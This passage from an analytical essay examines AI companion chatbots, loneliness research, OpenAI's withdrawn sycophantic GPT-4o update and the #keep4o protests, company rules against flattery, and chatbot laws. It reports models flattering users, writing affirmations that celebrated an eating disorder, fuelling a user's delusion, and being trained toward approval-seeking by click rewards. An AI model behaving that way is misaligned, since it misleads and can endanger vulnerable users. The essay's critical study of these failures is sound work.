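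More intensive use was itself associated with higher well-being, perhaps partly because of how the researchers measured intensity. For example, one item on their scale is whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots, and cheerful people may be more inclined to agree. The size of the companionship gap also depends on what the researchers control for. In a model that controls for people's social networks but not for how intensively they use chatbots, the gap is about a fifth of a point and only just distinguishable from zero.

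The finding about personal disclosure is not evidence against confiding in a chatbot. Of the conversations in which people revealed most about themselves, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. People in that much distress would report low well-being even if the chatbot had helped them. Because they were surveyed only once, the results cannot show whether they felt better or worse than before they confided in it.

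*Living with AI Companions* went back to Character.AI users after about a year. Of 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second. For each kind of chatbot use, such as its intensity, the researchers fitted an equation of this form, where 1 and 2 stand for the two surveys:

well-being₂ = a × well-being₁ + b × use₂ + c × use₁ + other factors

c was close to zero for every kind of use. If chatbot use gradually lowered people's well-being, we might expect c to be clearly negative, because people who used chatbots more at the start would be worse off a year later than others who had started equally happy. Heavy users did tend to remain heavy users, and heavy use at the time of the second survey went with lower well-being. But this indirect link was tiny, since an extra standard deviation of intensity at the start went with a drop of only 0.03 standard deviations in well-being through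 continued use.

The researchers also measured later chatbot use and well-being in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first. In a simulation, they replaced use at the second survey with estimates of use at earlier points in the year. The further back the estimates went, the weaker the link with well-being. This could mean that only recent use does harm, or that people use chatbots more when they are already unhappy.

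The same study has some evidence about dependence. An extra standard deviation of intensity at the start roughly doubled the odds that someone was still using chatbots a year later. Among the 331 people who carried on, the number who described their chatbots as companions rose from 173 to 217. The other 108 of the 439 users had stopped altogether, so about a quarter were able to give up chatbots, even though most of the 439 had already been on Character.AI for months.

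### Lonely users and missing answers

Surveys regularly find that people who talk to chatbots about their lives are lonelier than people who don't. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) reports this pattern in a German survey of nearly 3,300 people, where it was strongest among men and young people. CRÉDOC, a French research centre, found that 40% of people who use AI for emotional or social purposes often or always feel lonely, compared with 18% of everyone else.

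These figures could arise even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness, provided lonely people were about three times as likely to try one. In a group of 1,000 people, 200 of them lonely, if 15% of the lonely people and 5% of the others take up a chatbot, there will be 30 lonely users and 40 who are not lonely. About 43% of users will then be lonely, compared with 18% of non-users, which is very close to what CRÉDOC found. CRÉDOC's other results make such a difference in uptake plausible, since 17% of people with four or five complaints such as insomnia, back pain and depression used AI in this way, compared with 6% of those with none.

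Following people over time, as Folk and Dunn did, is a better way to find out whether chatbot use or loneliness came first, though an event such as a divorce can still cause both.

People also drop out of long studies, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. In the Character.AI follow-up, average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first average includes all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who came back. People with lower well-being were more likely to come back, so the average would have dropped even if nobody's life satisfaction had changed.

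The 37% retention rate is very low, but the reason for it is somewhat reassuring. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and about 700 of the 743 people they lost were no longer active there. Most people probably leave such a site for reasons unrelated to Character.AI. But some may have left because they found a job or had less free time, and those people may also have become less lonely.

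To correct for this, the researchers used a method that the economist James Heckman developed. They first estimated each person's chance of returning, Φ(z), from their answers to the first survey and their record of completed tasks on Prolific. They then added an extra term to the equation for well-being:

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The term λ is largest for people who returned although they seemed unlikely to. If these people are unusual in some way that the survey did not measure and that also affects their well-being, λ should account for the difference.

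The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to their well-being. The number of tasks someone has completed on Prolific is a reasonable choice, though an imperfect one, because a person who spends all day on paid surveys may be out of work and have little company. The correction makes the results more credible, but it can't replace the missing answers.

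### How a chatbot can comfort people and leave them lonelier

The short experiments measure how lonely people feel just after a conversation, and the longer ones measure how lonely they are in general. In an invented example, a man's loneliness is usually 50 out of 100. Each evening he talks to a companion and his loneliness falls to 43, but it is back to 50 by morning. Because the evenings are now bearable, he stops going to his Thursday dinner with friends, and over a month his usual level rises to 53. Researchers who questioned him before and after each conversation would correctly find that his loneliness fell by seven points each time, while researchers who questioned him at the start and end of the month would correctly find that it rose by three.

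Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack" in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The comparison is apt because the harm depends on whether the companion displaces time with people, as a snack can spoil dinner. If the man had no Thursday dinner to miss, he would keep the seven points each evening and lose nothing. If the companion gave him the confidence to invite someone else, he would be better off in both ways.

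This also means that users cannot easily tell from their own experience whether a companion is good for them. They notice the relief because it comes during the conversation. They are much less likely to notice a dinner that didn't happen, and even less likely to blame the chatbot for it. A company that asks for a rating at the end of each conversation will also record the relief and miss the lost dinner, so it would count the French conversations as a success.

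The question about freedom matters most here of the four questions about dependence. A companion chatbot that slowly replaces someone's friends makes him less free, even if it never flatters him, while one that makes his evenings easier without displacing anyone leaves him about as free as he was.

### Who seems to gain and who seems to lose

People who are already lonely show the clearest gains. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, participants in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues who had reported more loneliness beforehand felt better after using the chatbot. Osmonbekov also mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. If the pilot had no comparison group, some of the improvement may be natural recovery, since people often join such programmes when they are loneliest. Still, a chatbot may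 displace less company for older people who live alone.

The effect on people with few friends is less clear. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and more willing to tell them personal things. They also had lower well-being, as people with few friends generally do, but using a chatbot for companionship did not meaningfully narrow or widen this gap. A companion chatbot does not seem to make up for missing friends, and the survey gives no sign that it hurts isolated people more than others.

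The figures in Zhang and colleagues' paper suggest that intensive chatbot use went with higher well-being on average, and that the link was stronger among people with smaller networks. Zhang and colleagues describe the same result by saying that a large network mattered less to the well-being of heavy users. Stanford HAI's article says instead that intense use among people with small networks went with poor well-being. The link in the paper's figures might arise because isolated people get more out of chatbots, or because isolated people who are doing well are more willing to use them heavily. Either way, it is a poor reason to tell isolated people to avoid chatbots.

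Personality probably matters too. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026), a survey of 277 AI companion users, found that the intimacy users form with their companions in response to loneliness varies with age and attachment style (a person's habitual way of relating to those they are close to). The same warning or time limit would therefore be too strict for some users and too weak for others.

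Lonely people who are surrounded by possible friends may lose the most by relying on a chatbot. A new student who spends her evenings with a chatbot like Sam misses the weeks when her classmates are easiest to get to know, and the trial at UBC suggests that texting one of them would do her more good. A university could help lonely students by copying that part of the trial for almost nothing. Researchers still need to run a long trial with people who have nobody suitable to text. The trial would offer a companion chatbot to some of them and not to others, and measure visits and phone calls as well as self-reported loneliness.

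## The flattering GPT-4o update and the protest at its withdrawal

Researchers can rarely take a chatbot away from people who are attached to it, but companies do so whenever they retire a model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, for a long time the default model in ChatGPT, twice, and thousands of people protested. The most flattering version had lasted only a few days and was gone more than three months before the first protest, so the dates don't quite support the simple account people sometimes give, in which users were upset at losing a chatbot built to flatter them.

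### Four days in April

The update started reaching users on Thursday 24 April 2025, and everyone had it by the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. They changed its standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI admits that, besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it wrote.

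In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably made this worse. Memory sometimes did too, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally increases flattery.

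An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose training scores each answer by a weighted average of two rewards. The main reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.5 points, and users' clicks favour the flattering one by 1 point. If clicks have a weight of 20%, the candid answer wins:

0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

When clicks have a weight of 30%, the flattering answer loses by 0.05. At 40%, it wins by 0.1. If the weight starts at 20%, two changes that each add ten percentage points would therefore pass a test separately, but together they would train the model to flatter.

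### Why the tests missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results were generally good. It also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the old version, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

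Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had said that the updated model's behaviour felt "slightly off". They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company chose to go by users' approval over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up clicks and had just begun training the model on the same kind of click. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on such a test. The testers' vague impression was better evidence, even though it came from a few people and nobody could quantify it.

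OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block its launch even when users like the model. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

### The first withdrawal

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days and that OpenAI had the model write its own eulogy during the presentation of GPT-5. Many users did not find the eulogy funny. They protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

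The restored GPT-4o was not the April version, but it still had a reputation for pleasing people. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and most fitted none of Lai's categories, so the percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general.

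Posts that complained about losing a choice were almost twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% compared with 15%). This is not very surprising, since objecting that a company has taken away a choice is close to claiming a right to it. But these posts were not reliably more likely to use the language of grief, which suggests that anger at OpenAI's conduct was partly separate from attachment to the model.

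*The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) contains a similar mix of comments in Japanese and English. One Japanese user had cried all morning. An English-speaking user wanted the old model back because the new one struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. Boles describes a study by De Freitas in which the share of negative posts on ChatGPT forums rose from 20% to 33% after the change.

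Paying users had GPT-4o again, but in September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional subject, whichever model they had selected. Someone who had paid to keep GPT-4o for comfort could therefore lose it when she was upset.

### OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment

In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. Dataconomy reports more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people. The signs included exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

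OpenAI warns that its system for detecting rare conversations produces false positives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 100,000 users really have such an attachment. If the system finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everybody else, or another 70 people, it will flag 150 people in total. The estimate would then be 0.15%, and nearly half of the people flagged would be mistakes. The estimate could also be too low, since someone can be deeply attached to a chatbot without showing it in what they write. If the system flags different people in different weeks, more people will show these signs over a year than in any one week.

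Even a perfectly accurate count of attached users would not show that ChatGPT had harmed them, because some may have been isolated before they started using it. The count also covers all ChatGPT users, so it cannot show whether those using GPT-4o were more attached than other users.

In the same publication, OpenAI reported that clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations about emotional reliance found 42% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This is evidence that the newer model more closely followed OpenAI's policy of encouraging contact with other people. The clinicians did not study what happened to the users, and in their reviews of sensitive conversations they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

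*15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a document that an OpenAI employee gave to The New York Times. According to the document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. This figure does not measure attachment, since most people who ask a chatbot how to answer a difficult text message are presumably not attached to it.

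### The final retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the model's popularity, because only paying users could choose it. If the figure is a share of all users, and one in twenty paid, for example, then about 2% of paying users chose GPT-4o each day.

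OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that the retirement went ahead on the planned date. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside customised chatbots until 3 April. Developers could still reach some versions through OpenAI's programming interface, but on 17 February OpenAI removed the version that matched ChatGPT's. The latest remaining version dated from November 2024. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date when GPT-4o will leave the programming interface too.

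The second protest was larger than the first. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, and posting peaked around the February retirement. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes:

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
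| The model's style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Help with particular tasks, or a shared history | 11% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a post could give two reasons. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and Wu's checks of its work are still preliminary. The average account posted about ten times, so a fairly small number of committed campaigners wrote many of the posts.

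Some users are still campaigning to save GPT-4o. 量子位's Chinese report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes an October 2026 proposal that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could run it themselves. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that fans of GPT-5.6 also mourned when OpenAI set a retirement date for it in November.

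### Harm from dependence, or the loss of something good

Many critics see the protest itself as a symptom of unhealthy dependence. OpenAI had offered a replacement, yet people wrote that they could not stop crying, and one called GPT-4o "my everything". An OpenAI employee publicly called the model insufficiently aligned and said he hoped it would die soon. The remark was harsh, but the worry behind it is serious. If a model wins people's affection partly by agreeing with them, they will resist its replacement by a safer one, and a company that gives in to them will keep the worse model running.

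A chatbot's agreement can also do serious harm. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* describes Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, who became delusional after asking ChatGPT to explain pi. Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, judged that more than 80% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks should have been flagged for problems such as excessive validation and unwavering agreement.

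The protesters' defenders can reply that people also grieve for things that were good for them. When a village church closes, its congregation may weep and sign petitions, but nobody concludes they were addicted. Many protesters had practical complaints, and those who made demands asked OpenAI to account for its decisions slightly more often than they asked for the model back. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. People formed meaningful bonds with them, but the studies did not demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

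Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the protesters' claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran GPT-4o and two later models through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief and loneliness, and a language model scored the replies out of 10. The three models' average empathy scores were almost identical, between 8.7 and 8.8. The newest model, GPT-5-mini, was better at recognising a crisis but slightly more likely to give advice best left to professionals. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

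This is a good reason not to want GPT-4o back for teenagers in distress, but it is weaker evidence that the protesters imagined their loss. All the models were instructed to be warm, scored near the top of the scale and had no history with the user. Two friends can be equally kind without being interchangeable, and a test of empathy would not measure a sense of humour or a year of shared jokes.

Both sides would expect grief, so the intensity of the protest doesn't show which is right. Some protesters were probably better off without GPT-4o, and others had lost a good writing partner. Both could easily have been true of the same person.

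### Evidence that would tell them apart

Researchers would learn more from how these users fared afterwards. If GPT-4o had been taking the place of other people, its users should have become less lonely after the initial shock, and perhaps better at tolerating disagreement. If it had mainly been doing them good, they should have stayed worse off than similar people who kept it.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives the pessimists some support. People who gave up AI assistants remained less lonely two weeks after the experiment ended, although their mood and other measures of well-being had not detectably changed. But they had agreed to stop, and most of them used AI for productivity, so we may learn little from them about someone who lost Rui.

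OpenAI could have run a much better test at little cost by withdrawing GPT-4o from a random half of its users a month before the rest, giving both groups the same notice, and asking both about their friendships, work and mood. Comparing ordinary subscribers with the businesses that kept the model until April would be a poor substitute, because people who use a chatbot for work differ in too many ways from people who confide in one.

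A second test would separate warmth from flattery. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company can train the two independently. If so, OpenAI could let former GPT-4o users try two unlabelled models that are equally friendly, only one of which flatters them. Users who were content with the candid model had probably missed GPT-4o's warmth, while those who kept returning to the flattering one would better fit the critics' description.

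### Undeserved praise and insecure access

The April model's approval clearly did not depend on real worth, since it would celebrate starvation. It is less clear whether the GPT-4o that people mourned did any better, but researchers can still test its praise while versions of it are available.

The users had little freedom, whichever reading is right. OpenAI took the model away, returned it to paying users, began switching models during emotional conversations, and finally gave two weeks' notice of its retirement. A novelist who had spent a year learning to work with GPT-4o was as exposed to these decisions as someone in love with it. The protesters showed some independence by organising, and in August they persuaded OpenAI to relent, but the company remained just as free to change its mind again.

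Releasing the weights would solve this problem for people who can run the model, but OpenAI could no longer correct their copies. A teenager who was self-harming could keep confiding in a model that was slow to detect the self-harm.

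## What companies and legislators now require

*SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how closely models follow their makers' published guidelines, points out that the flattering GPT-4o update broke OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does the same for Claude in a document it calls a constitution. Both companies tell their models not to flatter people or encourage unhealthy reliance. Lawmakers in California and New York have instead mostly required notices and crisis procedures. China's internet regulator has gone further and drafted a ban on designing chatbots to make users dependent.

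### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic released its constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026 and uses it directly in training (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can provide it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

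They also hold Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people set for themselves. It should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift, and should engage critically with speculative ideas instead of offering "empty validation". In one of their examples, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily reply that nothing could have been done. It could point out that things look clearer in hindsight, and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared. This would comfort the owner without saying anything false, much as Rousseau's tutor consoles Emile.

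Askell and Carlsmith count selective emphasis as a possible form of deception. That should rule out quoting only a novelist's six best sentences when she asks whether she has talent. Claude also chooses what to emphasise when it consoles the pet's owner, but this does not give the owner a false answer to the question.

These requirements are not absolute. Askell and Carlsmith list seven things that Claude must never do, such as helping to build biological weapons, and flattery is not among them. Claude has to weigh a user's long-term well-being against other considerations, including the user's right to run their own life. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and Askell and Carlsmith expect to keep revising it.

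Asking whether someone would endorse a reliance after reflecting on it is close to asking whether it leaves them free, but the answers can differ. A man whose evenings with a chatbot have gradually replaced dinners with his friends may sincerely endorse the arrangement because he hasn't noticed how rarely they eat together now. After months with a companion that never disagrees with him, he may also have decided that friends are too much trouble. The test would work better if he considered what he had lost by relying on the chatbot, but Claude usually can't know that from a single conversation.

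### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI first released its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. The 27 October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), had a rule called "Respect real-world ties", which barred the assistant from any relationship that undermined a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The rule was root-level, so neither users nor developers were supposed to be able to override it, even in a romantic companion built on an OpenAI model.

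The rule came with examples. When a user confesses romantic feelings, the assistant can reply warmly that such feelings are natural, and that they are fine if they don't lead the user to withdraw from the rest of life. It should not reply that it feels a special connection too and sees the user in a way other people never could. When a user is lonely, the assistant can offer to talk, but it should not say it wishes it could hold them.

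Under another root-level rule, the assistant should affirm what a user feels without affirming an ungrounded belief that might cause distress. If a man thinks newscasters can read his mind, the assistant can sympathize with his stress but should not agree that they can. OpenAI also compared the assistant to a conscientious employee, who doesn't say yes to everything but respects the other person's final decision.

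The 2025 text was less explicit about time spent. It barred the assistant from pursuing goals of its own, including revenue for OpenAI, but did not mention keeping people talking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the same rule also bars the assistant from pursuing time on the site that does not benefit the user. That is a sensible aim, but the company still has to decide which time is beneficial. Someone who feels better after each conversation would probably call all of that time beneficial.

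OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that it had reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that models should still not tell people what they seem to want to hear. The Model Spec also has a new default about supporting human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

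Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Constantin does not list the rule on real-world ties among the changes, so it has probably survived in some form. OpenAI dropped sections on loving humanity and being curious because it treated these traits as matters of style. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake because he does not consider loving humanity a matter of style.

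A new OpenAI passage that Mowshowitz quotes comes close to Anthropic's idea of reflection. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also against one that privately decides what a person really wants. The model should consider how someone might respond with more information or more time to think. For example, it might mention that they could regret sending an angry email, then leave the decision to them. This seems better than having the model guess what people would endorse, since a chatbot that cannot know whether a man misses his friends can still ask when he last saw them.

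Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model much about difficult cases. The 2025 examples about companionship have the same weakness. Few people would defend a chatbot that tells a lonely stranger how special they are to it. It is harder to decide what the chatbot should say to a housebound widow who has talked to it every evening for a year, when it can't suggest calling her friends because they have died.

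### Ranking and the company's own power

Both companies' rules address two of the four questions about dependence fairly well. A model that follows the rules will give praise that reflects real worth and withhold praise that a user hasn't earned, which matters most to someone who wants an opinion on an essay.

Neither Anthropic's passages on flattery nor OpenAI's rule on real-world ties addresses praise that ranks the user above other people. A chatbot that claims to see a user as others never could commits a different fault, because it ranks itself above the user's friends. Claude Mythos Preview's only stated reason for not estimating a user's intelligence was a lack of information. If it had been given forty essays and a set of exam results, it might honestly have told the user that they were cleverer than most people, and nothing in Anthropic's passages would have discouraged it.

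It is unclear how much this omission matters, because experiments have had conflicting results on whether flattery makes people rank themselves higher. Users also sometimes need to know their rank, for instance before applying to a competitive course. But a company could easily have its models compare a user's work with that user's earlier work unless the user asks for a different comparison.

The rules also do little to protect users' freedom where it depends on the company. They cover how a model should treat people who rely on it, but even if a model followed all of them, the company could still withdraw it with two weeks' notice.

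### How far Claude follows the rules

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Anthropic has published more detailed figures for Claude. For the guidance study, it started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position under pressure, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Sycophancy was most common in conversations about spirituality, at 38%, compared with 25% for relationships and 9% overall.

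Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they account for about 1,100 of the roughly 3,400 sycophantic ones. Anthropic therefore concentrated its training on relationship conversations. The figure for spirituality is harder to interpret. If a woman asks what a dream means in her religion, an answer that stays within her religion may be polite rather than sycophantic. Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to explain a tarot card without discussing whether tarot works, and a grader that looks for pushback might mark some such answers as sycophantic.

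To improve Claude's behaviour, Anthropic made up conversations about relationships in which users pushed back or gave a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded the replies against the constitution.

The halved rate of flattery in Claude Opus 4.7's relationship guidance comes from a deliberately difficult test. Researchers had the model continue real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user, as if the earlier replies were its own. The result therefore does not measure how often Opus 4.7 flatters people in ordinary use. A new model might also have done somewhat better without any special training, because the researchers picked conversations in which older models had already failed. Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement.

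In another study, Anthropic examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for exchanges that could weaken people's judgement by distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 could seriously distort someone's beliefs, one in 2,100 their values and one in 6,000 their actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70 for each kind.

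The distortion of values is the most relevant to esteem, because it included conversations in which Claude judged a user's personal worth. Claude most often distorted beliefs through sycophantic validation, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "EXACTLY". Signs of severe attachment to Claude appeared in about one conversation in 1,200. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% isn't directly comparable, because it counts people rather than conversations.

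The researchers also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than usual. But ratings fell below the usual level when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice or value judgements. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then regretted it. One wrote, "I should have listened to my intuition". However, users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated the conversations favourably.

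Only some users rate conversations, probably when a conversation is unusually good or bad, so these results may not hold for everyone. The results are still a good reason not to train a model on ratings given straight after a reply. They also show a weakness in asking what people would endorse on reflection. A man who sends his ex-girlfriend a foolish message soon hears back from her, but nobody may ever correct a man who comes to believe a false theory. He can reflect for months and still endorse the conversations that led him to it.

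Less sycophantic models would not solve the whole problem, because in many of these conversations users asked Claude to tell them what to do, and it did. Anthropic also acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time, as dependence does. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers cannot tell whether this was because Claude, its users, or the users' feedback habits had changed.

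### Notices and crisis procedures in California and New York

Laws bind companies more firmly than their own rules, which they can rewrite at any time. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant can meet this definition, which matters because many people use ChatGPT for company.

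Operators must tell people they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

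SB 243 does not forbid flattery or designing for dependence. An earlier version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. It would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Newsom feared that such broad restrictions might amount to a ban on minors using chatbots at all.

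New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell all users, including adults, that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. The law covers systems that remember a user, sustain a dialogue about personal matters and ask unprompted emotional questions. An assistant that discusses feelings only when users bring them up may therefore fall outside the law, even if they talk to it every night.

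An inspector can easily check whether a company obeys these laws by opening an account, timing the reminders and sending messages that suggest a risk of suicide. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and Californians injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in danger or that the company has become better at noticing them.

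The notices will probably do little about dependence, because a chatbot can sway people or make them feel guilty even when they know it is an AI. And someone who talks to a companion for forty minutes every evening will never see the three-hour reminder.

### China's ban on designing for dependence

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025. The final wording may differ, but the draft deals with dependence much more directly than either American law. It would bar providers from designing services with the goal of replacing people's social lives, controlling their psychology or inducing addiction and dependence. It would also require them to assess how dependent their users are, step in when someone shows extreme emotions or signs of addiction, and remind users to take a break after two hours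 of continuous use.

An inspector would have trouble proving a company's design goals, since few companies would write down that they wanted users to become dependent. The inspector would learn more from what the company rewards in training and which metrics it uses to decide whether to launch a new model. The company's stated goals hardly matter if it launches whichever model brings people back most often.

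The duty to assess dependence has a different problem, which is that researchers do not agree on what counts as dependence. A system that looks for a rare condition will also flag many people who don't have it. Assessment would require companies to monitor their users' feelings closely, and a company could use the same information to keep people talking.

Other parts of the draft are easier to enforce. Providers of emotional companionship must let users leave when they ask to, and may not hold them back by continuing the conversation. Inspectors could check this by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' test of how chatbots respond to goodbyes.

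Under the draft, providers should also withdraw features properly, for example by announcing the change in advance. Such a rule would have helped Replika's users in February 2023, when flirtation disappeared without warning. But the rule may not cover a change of personality, since a company could make a companion colder overnight while keeping every feature.

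## Arguments for and against withholding validation

Even if a company bans flattery, it must still decide what its assistant should tell someone who badly wants to hear that she is good. Suppose a student on a writing course shares a story about two brothers selling their late father's boat, and asks whether she is more talented than her classmates. The story is good for a beginner, but the assistant has not read her classmates' work.

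### Three replies to a student

The assistant could praise her unconditionally, calling the story stunning and her obviously the most gifted writer in the class. It could refuse to appraise the story on the grounds that art is subjective. Or it could give a specific appraisal, for example that the brothers' haggling over the price shows their grief without naming it, but the last page then explains it. It would decline to rank her, since it has not read the other stories, and suggest she ask her teacher and two classmates when they first guessed what the brothers were really arguing about.

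| Question | Unconditional praise | Refusal to appraise | Specific appraisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the praise track real worth? | No, a bad story would get it too | There is no praise | Yes, if the assistant reads well |
| Does it require ranking above others? | Yes | No | No |
| Can its source judge and withhold? | No | It withholds from everyone, so it does not judge | Yes, within the limits of its judgement |
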